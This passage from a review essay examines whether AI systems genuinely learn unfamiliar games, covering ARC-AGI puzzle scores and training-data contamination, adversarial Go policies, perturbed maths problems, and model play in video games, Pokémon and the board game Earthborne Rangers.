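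Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on millions of games nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. The networks had apparently learned the parts of the position needed to predict the next move. Networks whose representations matched the real board more closely also did better on new questions, such as which colour had more pieces.

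Other researchers had read the position of the pieces from a network's internal activity while it played Othello. Vafa and colleagues reply that this doesn't show that the network uses the information when it learns something new.

A related debate is whether ordinary training produces "fractured" representations, in which a network handles one idea in several unconnected pieces. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued that it does. They compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by picking ones they liked, and others came from ordinary training. Changing a single number in a bred network could open and close the skull's mouth, while similar changes in a conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that made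 little sense.

If large language models are also like this, revising a representation could be hard for them, because one revision would require many separate changes. But Kumar and colleagues showed this only for tiny networks that each draw one picture. A language model learns about a huge variety of things, which may force it to reuse the same representations.

None of this rules out current models revising a representation while playing. Vafa and colleagues studied what small, specialised networks learned in training and how further training built on it. A reasoning model's weights stay fixed during a game, and it revises its representation through its reasoning and notes. It could have a messy internal representation of orbits and still write down Newton's law, test it and use it.

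### New rules and new vocabularies

Most of the repairs described so far changed a rule, but some changed the vocabulary, meaning the objects, properties and relations the player uses to state the rules. The checkerboard problem requires a change of vocabulary. No new rule about where to place dominoes will help, and the solver has to add the numbers of black and white squares to the vocabulary.

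| Problem | First description | Revised description | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol in ls20 | It keeps its colour | A marker changes its colour | A rule |
| Patrol in tu93 | It moves out of the way | Contact from the side destroys it | A rule |
| Pistons in ka59 | They extend downwards | They extend away from the surface that holds them | A rule, using a relation it had ignored |
| Hidden rule about letters | Which letters come first and last | How many there are of each letter | The vocabulary |
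| Checkerboard | Where the dominoes go | How many squares there are of each colour | The vocabulary |

EMPA, the program that learned games by forming theories, could revise its rules, but only using the types of interaction its designers had listed. A language model that writes its own program is not limited to a fixed list of this kind.

Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a text game with a hidden rule about letters. The player types strings made of the letters a, b, c and d, and learns whether each one fits the rule. Astra found that "a" fit, and guessed that a string has to end in a. But "ba" didn't fit, so it added that the string also has to start with a, which was only a variation on the first guess. Then "ac" fit, although it ends in c. Astra gave up on positions and guessed that a string needs more a's than b's. It tested this guess on three more strings and found that "baa" and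 "cad" fit and "abba" didn't, as the new rule predicted. It then classified all eight test strings correctly.

This is a real but small change of vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues present it as an ordinary revision of a hypothesis. Counting letters is a standard operation in Python, so Astra had a ready-made alternative.

Courtis and colleagues built a method for detecting that a vocabulary is missing something. The rules of these games involve no chance, so the same action in the same situation should always have the same effect. If it doesn't, the player must be treating two different situations as one. The software groups past moves by type of object, action and circumstances, looks for groups with mixed results, and asks the model for a distinction that would separate them. It then scores how uncertain each new group still is:

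uncertainty = 1 − (number of times the most common result occurred) ÷ (number of observations + 1)

Suppose a player has pressed a button eight times, and a gate opened five times and stayed shut three times. By this formula the uncertainty is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. The model then generates a possible factor, whether the player is carrying a key. If the gate opened all five times with the key and never without it, the uncertainty falls to 0.17 with the key and 0.25 without it, which justifies including "carrying a key" in the description. The remaining uncertainty reflects the small number of trials, so the system may test the button without the key again.

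With Opus 4.8, this method raised the average score on the public games from 58.2% to 78.4%. In the nine games where the method changed how many levels the system finished, the full system discovered 920 different effects, compared with 449 without it. Both versions could account for nearly everything they had observed. The weaker version failed mostly because it repeated familiar actions and didn't observe enough to show that its description was inadequate.

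A vocabulary can also be hard to replace. Courtis and colleagues had models write programs for one game in several styles. Programs that sorted everything into types of object sometimes did so wrongly when there was still little evidence, and fixing them later took far more work. Vague notes are safer early on because they don't tie the model to particular object types.

These cases show that machines can correct rules, add new kinds of object, and switch to a different familiar vocabulary. But no machine in them worked out a new description after every familiar one had failed. This fits the sceptics' prediction that when a description fails, models will try variations of it or borrow another ready-made one. Opus 4.8's guesses about the goal of sk48 also fit that prediction.

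But the sceptics should be careful about the standard they set, because colours and counting are also familiar ideas, and many people still need hints to apply them to the checkerboard. Nobody has compared how many hints people and machines need on similar puzzles that are new to both. The checkerboard would not work for this comparison, because language models have almost certainly read the solution.

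High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show whether machines rebuild a failed representation either. Its levels build on one another, so players often have to extend their representation of a game but seldom have to replace it. A better test would be a game in which one way of describing the board works well for four levels and is useless on the fifth. Researchers could then count how many moves people and machines make before they abandon that description.

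## Whether the test tasks lie outside the training data

Learning a game in few moves, or correcting a mistaken understanding of it, is much less impressive if the player has already practised on thousands of similar games. Most of the ARC-AGI-3 games are secret, and ARC Prize has written that they therefore "can't be memorized". This is true of the solutions to particular games, but a hidden task can still be very similar to tasks in a model's training data. The two earlier sets of ARC puzzles show how hard such similarity is to detect.

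### How practice can cover a hidden test

Suppose every puzzle in a test applies three operations in order, such as removing the grey squares, reflecting what is left and recolouring the largest object. If the designers choose from 100 operations, there are a million possible rules. A company that generates three million practice puzzles at random has a 95% chance of including any particular rule. In a hidden test of 120 puzzles, about 114 would use a rule that a model trained on the practice puzzles had already seen on other grids, even though nobody had leaked the test.

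Longer rules are much harder to cover. If each rule combined five operations, there would be ten billion rules, and three million puzzles would include at most 0.03% of them. A model could do well on the five-step puzzles only if it had also learned to combine operations in new ways. These numbers are invented, and real ARC puzzles don't come from a fixed list of operations, but training data can still cover a test's rules to a lesser degree when its tasks resemble one another.

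Practice puzzles are also easy to make. In a method described by the ARC Prize Foundation, a model writes new puzzles and solves them, software checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The foundation thinks repeating this process can produce millions of tasks, enough to greatly reduce a model's need to adapt during the test.

Competitors have openly used generated puzzles for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) mentions Re-ARC, a program that produces unlimited new examples of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), NVIDIA's winning system from 2025 trained on 3.26 million samples. These include altered copies of the same puzzles, so the number of distinct puzzles is smaller.

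### From below 20% to above 90%

An ARC puzzle usually has about three solved examples. Each is a pair of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts at completing a new pair. In one puzzle, red line segments act as mirrors, and the solver has to add the reflections of some light-blue diamonds. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a solver can't rely on memorised answers.

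People can solve most of these puzzles. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, though in another study paid online workers averaged 77% on a public set. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines more steps in each puzzle. The Foundation says these puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the older ones. The average person solved 60% of them, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches.

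Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at about 20% or below until 2024, while language models grew enormously. Reasoning models then changed the picture within about a year:

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | About 20% |
| Late 2024 | Best open-source competition entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% |
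| November 2025 | Competition winner (NVIDIA) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's leaderboard | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

The competition entries ran on limited hardware, while o3 used more than $200 of computing per puzzle to get its score. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026.

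Vakde, who built the cheap ARC-AGI-1 solver, thinks that progress like this comes mostly from generated practice. He points out that reasoning models which did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly when ARC-AGI-2 appeared. He argues that if they had learned to reason in general, they should have done well on both, so they must have learned to solve a particular kind of puzzle.

The drop in scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new puzzles are also harder for people. Vahdati and colleagues also found that scores fell by a factor of two to three for every type of method, including those that search for a program to solve each puzzle. If scores fell only because the training data covered the new puzzles less well, they should have fallen less for methods that depend less on practice.

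EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the 2026 winner's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so its score can't come from leaked answers unless the private set itself leaked. But an offline system can still use a model that was trained on similar puzzles. Frieder, who scored 87.22% on the same contest's public leaderboard, used a version of an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, while NVIDIA's winning model in 2025 had only 4 billion. In Frieder's system, several agents wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the solved examples, and another agent revised their answers. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the larger model, and nobody outside the company that trained it knows how many ARC-like puzzles were in its training data.

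### Gemini's colours

Models usually receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, while people see the same grids in colour, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The instructions had not mentioned ARC or colours. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded that ARC data must be well represented in what the model had learned.

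This is good evidence that Gemini had been exposed to the benchmark before, since the digits could stand for any colours and the model is unlikely to have matched two of them correctly by chance. It doesn't show much about how far the exposure helped, because the colour code is public and a person could learn it from an article about ARC without practising a single puzzle. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't reveal the rule that solves a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe the exposure helps models, but they say they can't measure by how much or tell whether the companies intended the exposure.

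Researchers could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols and see whether the score falls. A fall would suggest that the model depends on recognising the format. A steady score would not rule out that the model had been trained on thousands of similar puzzles, because developers often include recoloured copies in the training data to teach models that the colours don't matter.

### Learning with little practice

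Systems whose training is known give a better idea of how much practice ARC puzzles require. CompressARC is the clearest example because it learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It starts with just 76,000 random weights and adjusts them to describe the puzzle as briefly as possible.

Other systems are trained from scratch on many ARC puzzles. They include two small networks that repeatedly revise their answers, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that HRM's unusual architecture added little compared with a similar-sized transformer (the standard type of network in language models). Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated each puzzle as an image and trained a vision network on ARC data alone.

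Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. AlexNot tries out and varies short programs, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns based on core knowledge, and keeps the programs that describe the examples most compactly. It takes about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.

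| System | What it practised on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20–34% | 4% |
| HRM | ARC-style puzzles | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | ARC-style puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-style puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Hu's vision network | ARC puzzles | 60.4% | – |
| AlexNot | Nothing | – | 13.33% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between systems mean little. But a system can solve a fair share of ARC-AGI-1 without training on internet text or millions of generated puzzles.

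A system trained "from scratch" may still have prepared for the test puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that networks such as HRM train on the solved examples from those puzzles, as Vakde's network does. That seems fair, since every solver gets those examples. However, these networks can also learn from all the other puzzles at once, and Vakde says that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles. Vakde's network scored 44%, but only 20% when trained on each puzzle separately, so practice on other puzzles accounted for more than half of its success.

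Learning during the test also matters a lot. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a network with 50 million weights solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles before test-time training and 47.75% afterwards. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the higher score also came from generating 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each puzzle and submitting the best two. Still, a system that had only stored solutions in training would not have gained so much from a few more examples.

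Designers can also put knowledge into a system without training it. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) acknowledges that its system, CompressARC, relies on components engineered specifically for these puzzles, as older hand-built solvers do. The same concern applies to AlexNot's pattern detectors. TRM is usually described as having 7 million weights, but that count leaves out the separate codes it learns for individual puzzles, which Vakde estimates contain more than 100 million weights.

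Systems without large-scale training are at a disadvantage on ARC-AGI-2. Small systems scored below 10% in 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with a harness that repeatedly revised its answers. In 2026, however, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. This is well above the winning score in 2025, but that score came from the private puzzles, and the new model may have trained on generated puzzles.

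So large models have some advantage on ARC-AGI-2 that small ones mostly lack. It could be practice on similar puzzles, a better general ability to reason, or both. We can't tell which from the scores of small systems, but those scores do show that a decent score is not by itself a sign of contamination.

Training can also produce very high scores that don't carry over to new puzzles. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) report that their small model solved 96.1% of the training puzzles and 21.7% of the evaluation puzzles. The evaluation puzzles are also harder, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap.

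### Changing a familiar task

Another approach is to change a task that a machine does well. If the machine depends on having seen many similar cases, a change that takes the task outside those cases should lower the machine's performance more than that of a person who understands the task.

The best-known example is from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, described a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won through a trick rather than good play. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the program's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the group, learned the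 trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and strong players rarely create such rings, so the position was outside its training distribution even though the rules had not changed. A person who understands capturing can see that a ring is no safer than any other shape. KataGo had apparently learned something that worked for ordinary shapes but not for this one.

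KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the original attack. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeatedly training against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. Training on more examples had fixed the known cases without teaching the programs the general idea.

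However, the attacking program had practised for a huge number of games against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. No person has faced an opponent that trained against them in this way, and people might have exploitable habits too. A person who lost this way several times would probably start to watch for rings, which KataGo could not learn to do with fixed weights. These programs were also specialised, so they are a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would respond to an unfamiliar trick.

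Language models have shown a similar weakness. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small changes to 279 of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test so that the usual solution no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the original problems. Models sometimes applied the original method anyway, as people did in the water-jar experiments. Some of the altered problems were also harder than the originals, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to habit. Models have also improved greatly since then.

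*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent test, made up of 544 new questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in the same family differ in surface details, such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but test the same skill at the same difficulty.

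The researchers tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer each of the four versions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The best five did so for 86% of families on average. These models could get at least one answer right in every family, so they seldom lacked the ability completely.

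The figure of 86% is less of a failure than it sounds, because passing a family takes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass only 61% of families. The actual result is better because the mistakes cluster in certain questions. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

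People didn't have to meet the same standard. Four people tried the first question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The best models were therefore more accurate than a typical person on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had favoured people by keeping only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development and at least three of the four people had got right. Nobody asked the same people all four versions several times. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time, though people's mistakes probably cluster too.

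This exam is better evidence about the models' reliability than about what their training data covered. The questions were new, so the models can't have relied on remembered answers, but they tested familiar skills such as counting and reading. The headline result also combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model may fail on a different version of a question, or when it is given exactly the same question again. Only the first kind would suggest that the model depends on a particular wording or layout.

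### When the training data are secret

To tell whether a model learns generally or has only trained on a wide range of similar tasks, researchers would ideally train two copies of a leading model, one with practice tasks that resemble the test and one without, and compare their scores. Only the companies that build these models could afford this. They could also let an independent auditor search their training data for similar tasks, which would be much cheaper. Even a public statement about whether they had trained on generated ARC-style games would help, although outsiders couldn't verify it.

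If researchers can't see the training data, they should probably test the model on progressively less familiar tasks. For games, they could first change only the graphics, then the rules about how objects behave, then the type of goal, and finally the way a player interacts with the game. People would play the same versions, and if the model's performance dropped much more steeply than theirs, that would suggest its training had covered the less altered versions.

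With this method, designers have to guess which changes take a game further from the model's training data. A change that looks strange to a person might be common in generated games. Using several kinds of change would make a wrong guess less serious.

ARC-AGI-3's private games meet part of this standard. Their designers intended them to differ from the public games and gave them mechanics that rarely appear in the public set, so anyone generating practice games from that set would have to guess what the private ones contain. This improves on the earlier puzzles. According to the Foundation, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one in ARC-AGI-2, whereas most ARC-AGI-3 games are private.

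The games are also fairly well protected against leaks. The Foundation admits a small risk that the semi-private games could leak through companies' servers. But the fully private games aren't sent to those servers, and Tufa Labs's offline system still did well on the private games. Leaked solutions are therefore unlikely to explain why machines can now play these games.

Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The Foundation warns in its paper that a developer could train a system on many generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, and says the official leaderboard will discount such gains "to the extent possible". The Foundation can refuse a harness that contains special advice, but it can't inspect a company's training data. A company could have added such games to that data deliberately, or they could have been in public code that other people wrote for the competition.

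A high score after such practice would still mean something, because the practice could teach a model ways of exploring as well as particular mechanics. But the players at the test centre had no such preparation, and scores on the private games don't show how much the models had. Practice on similar games would be a much weaker explanation for high scores if models still needed no more moves than people in games with a type of goal and a way of interacting that no ARC game had used.

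## Whether the ability carries over to other kinds of game

ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and involve no chance, and ARC Prize acknowledges that this format is narrow. Most games that people play move in real time, take place in 3D scenes, depend on chance or opponents, or last for days. A machine that has learned how to learn games should be able to cope with many of these.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, proposed a much broader test, using games whose rules, objects or goals are unknown at the start or change during play. They want researchers to measure how a player's world model develops, as well as the final score. They distinguish a model of one situation, such as a mental map of New York, from abstract knowledge, such as everyday physics, which still applies in another city and speeds up learning there.

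Existing tests fall well short of this proposal. They mostly report scores, and they use different games and models, so we can't isolate the effect of each condition by comparing their results.

### Games that don't wait

A person in a racing game can watch the road and steer at the same time. A language model has to look at a picture, think, and then send a command, and by then the car may have crashed. Pausing the game while the model thinks shows how much of its poor play comes from this delay.

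Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, gave models ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II, Kirby's Dream Land and three that they keep secret. The models saw the screen and a short description of the aim and controls. In May 2025 the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, completed an average of 0.48% of each game. On three games that paused while the model thought, the best average was 1.6%.

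The threefold increase in these two models' scores comes entirely from averaging over fewer games. In both versions, they reached the first checkpoint of Kirby's Dream Land, which is worth 4.8%, and no checkpoint in any other game. Averaging that over ten games gives 0.48%, and over three games gives 1.6%. Pausing helped an older model, GPT-4o, reach the same checkpoint, and the researchers thought every model played better with pausing, but none got beyond the opening of a game.

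Much simpler tests showed that the models had trouble with control. The two best models could click on ten circles in a row, but neither could drag more than one circle out of ten along a path. Claude solved eight of ten small mazes, and Gemini solved five. One of the researchers completed all three tests through a similar interface. In a Zelda game, every model identified the exit at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character was standing.

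In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on a wider range of games. They chose 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, had a language model write simplified versions, and improved these with feedback from human players. They then recruited 106 people online, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models also got two minutes of game time, but the software paused the game every second to get their next key presses.

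The best model scored about 8% of the median person's score. This figure is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when some scores are close to zero. For example, a model that scored 25% on 65 games and the minimum of 1% on the other 35 would get 8%, although its ordinary average would be nearly 17%. The actual results were similar, with models making almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and usually scoring 10% to 30% of the human level on the rest. They beat the median person on a few easy games.

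Slow reactions don't explain the gap. On games that needed little timing, such as puzzles, the models' scores were about the same as on the whole set. Ying and colleagues also grouped the games by the ability that mattered most in each:

| Main demand | Games | Models' score, as a share of the median person's |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising and matching what is on screen | 17 | 15.5% |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3% |
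| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9% |
| Working out hidden rules | 3 | 4.2% |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6% |
| Working out what others intend | 1 | 3.4% |

The models did best at games that mainly tested vision, so poor vision can't fully explain why they did worse at others. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto a different one, which the game doesn't allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. However, GPT-5.2 also misread pictures, and in a game like Angry Birds it often fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, or away from the target.

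These results have limited bearing on whether machines can work out an unfamiliar game, because the models received a description of each game and only three games depended mainly on discovering hidden rules. The seven models also date from 2025, before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose. The researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, on the ten public games. It scored 12.5%, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the ordinary setup. Both the model and the software changed, so either could account for the improvement.

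### 3D scenes

In September 2026 an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player opens linked holes in walls and travels through them. Astra finished the game in about 24 hours and cost $571 to run at standard prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The software paused the game while Astra reasoned, and gave Astra the player's position as well as screenshots. The recording lasts about two hours with the pauses removed.

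Astra's run goes far beyond anything models managed in VideoGameBench a year earlier. But Portal came out in 2007, and solutions to its puzzles are widely available online. The run shows that a model can now turn pictures of a 3D space into successful actions when it has time to think. It is much weaker evidence that the model could work out a 3D game it had never read about. The enthusiast also warned against treating the run as a benchmark.

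Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that Astra cleared the first area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. Instead of images, it read files of game data and the messages that the game's server sends to a player's computer, so it never had to recognise a monster or judge a distance by eye. An online world presumably keeps moving while a player thinks, so this is some evidence that speed is no longer an absolute barrier. However, World of Warcraft is even better documented than Portal, and the first area of an online game is usually easy.

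*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind trained to see and move in many 3D games. The agent is built on a Gemini model and follows instructions, some as simple as going to a particular building. It can use some of its skills in games it did not train on. It can also practise a new game by itself, with Gemini setting tasks and judging the results.

SIMA 2 is good evidence that skills such as walking, looking around and using objects can carry over between games. It is weaker evidence about inferring an unknown goal, because someone who tells an agent what to do has already worked out part of the game for it. ARC-AGI-3 tests goal inference more than movement skills, since the player has to find the goal but only has to choose a key or a cell to move.

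### Chance, hidden cards and opponents

Chance makes rules harder to learn. Courtis and colleagues' method of finding missing distinctions relies on ARC-AGI-3 games having no randomness. In a card game, the same play can succeed once and fail the next time because of the shuffle, so a player needs more evidence before giving up a theory.

Opponents add a further difficulty, because their choices reveal something about what they know. In gin rummy, for example, players draw and discard cards to collect sets and runs, and an opponent who picks up a seven probably wants sevens. The games company Arkadium has published gin rummy ratings in which a higher number means a stronger player. The human baseline was 1843, while two models from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had 1702 and 1481. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a player at the human baseline would beat GPT-5.5 about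 69% of the time. Because gin rummy is a well-known game, the ratings measure how well models play more than how quickly they learn.

A model can play such games better if it writes a simulator instead of choosing every move directly. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe a system that works roughly like this:

1. The system plays a few games at random and records them.
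2. A language model reads the written rules and the records, then writes a program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move and recognises the end of the game.
3. The software tests the program on every recorded move, and the model corrects it until it passes or runs out of attempts.
4. A search method tries out many possible continuations in the program and picks a promising move.

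For games with hidden cards, the model also writes a function that generates a possible history of the game consistent with everything the player has seen, such as the player's own hand and the discards. The search then plans using many of these histories. In the harder version of the experiment, the system is never shown the opponents' cards, even in the practice games, so it can check the histories only against its own observations.

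The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine of ten games. Five had hidden information, and the researchers had invented four so that they could not have been in the model's training data. This is good evidence that a model can turn the rules of a new game into something a computer can search. But the researchers gave the system those rules in writing and compared it with another machine, not with people.

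The method also has a weakness with opponents, because the researchers check that an invented hand is possible but not that its probability is right. In gin rummy, such a program could correctly rule out every card it has seen and still fail to infer from an opponent's interest in sevens which cards they are likely to hold.

A simulator can also pass its tests and still lead to bad play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) confirms that searching in a simulator beats direct play in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but finds that a simulator that is accurate on random games may still not be good enough to play with. One reason is that random games can miss a rare rule. If a rule comes up in one random game out of 200, ten practice games would miss it 95% of the time, and a simulator without the rule would then pass every test, even though a good opponent could make the rule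 matter in every game.

This problem matters less when the player can correct the program during play, as models do in several of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. Lehrach and colleagues wrote their program once, before the real games began, to save computation. Writing a simulator may soon not require a leading model, since *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train small models to do it, including for games with hidden information.

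### Pokémon with and without a walkthrough

Pokémon games have become a popular test of playing long games because a person needs about 25 hours to finish one, and a model needs many thousands of actions. They rarely require quick reactions, but the player has to navigate a large world and remember what to do.

Early attempts were slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using software that read the game's memory and helped it navigate, took about 35,000 actions to get near the third of eight gyms in Pokémon Red. Google's Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, but with specially built tools and some direct instructions. Claude took more than a year and several new models to finish Red. *On getting unstuck* attributes Claude's progress to gradual gains in memory and spatial reasoning, less tunnel vision, and better tools, rather than a single breakthrough.

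In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by the hobbyist qingze, describes a later test in which a harness gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. The model won its first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.

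Its written reasoning showed that it relied on more than what was on the screen. It planned an errand involving "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game mentioned the item, although the instructions told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon.

To find out how much this knowledge helped, qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, ran the same model with the same harness on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that was probably absent from its training data. Each run lasted 2,000 turns:

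| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5–3 | 0.7–1 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote that it was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations it noted | 6 | 34 |

The model still learned to battle, catch creatures and save the game, and it won a rematch after writing down a plan. It mainly struggled to find its way. On turn 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures, and walked past. On turn 1,570 a character gave it a task there, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was. It had invented its own map notation for its notes, but this was evidently not enough to keep track of where things were on an island.

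This comparison fits the view that machines depend heavily on what they have read, but it includes only one run of each game. As qingze points out, the new game's first building is also a harder maze than anything at the start of FireRed. A planned follow-up will rearrange FireRed's map but keep its graphics and rules, so that memorised routes would be misleading.

Downing (September 2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, which is not a language model, had finished the game in under a week. Jev picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. A player with a list of sensible choices has much less to work out from the screen, so the result is weak evidence of how Jev would learn a new game.

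### Learning over many hours without pictures

The best evidence on long games that need neither vision nor speed comes from Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game. The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. The game is fairly obscure and almost entirely text, and it has no time pressure. Models get the rulebook but have to discover for themselves which achievements count.

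*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, gave the first results on 1 July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes, but they did not improve. They often pursued objectives while ignoring nearby dangers. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and could play for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and managed fewer than eight rounds a day.

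The models also explored too little. Players can build 32 broad types of deck, and the best may score twice as high as the worst, but the models mostly kept using the same few. Advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. The models could read everything they needed and take as long as they liked, so they failed at learning and planning, not at vision or speed.

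The results changed within a few months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models have averaged better than the median person since GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and have occasionally matched the best. The human group was small, with 15 people recruited through Epoch AI staff's personal and professional networks, of whom 13 stayed in the study. They had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, including one for reaching ten objectives, a score the organisers had labelled "better than AI" that summer.

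Models also began to benefit from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its score when it has to do well immediately. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

Astra's first results depended partly on a single card that let it avoid much of the game's usual difficulty with damage and travel. The best human player had found the same trick, while earlier models had used the card without exploiting its full power. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure broader learning. The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but discovering that a familiar card removes most of the usual problems is also a good example of learning from a game.

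Epoch AI took the July results as evidence that models were limited by their training distributions. The improvement since weakens that conclusion but doesn't refute it, because companies may have trained newer models on similar long tasks. Still, the models that improved at Earthborne Rangers came from the same period as those that mastered ARC-AGI-3, and the two tests have little in common on the surface. This is some of the best evidence that the progress extended beyond small grid puzzles.

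### What each kind of learner takes to the next game

The machines in these studies learn different things, so two that score the same on one game could perform very differently on another.

| Type of system | What it learns about a game | How much play it needs | What it takes to another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that chooses moves directly | Rules and tactics, kept in its context and notes | From a single attempt to about ten long playthroughs | General knowledge and reasoning, plus anything it has read about the new game |
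| Language model that writes a simulator | A program of the rules | The written rules and a few random games | Skill at writing programs, but it needs a new simulator |
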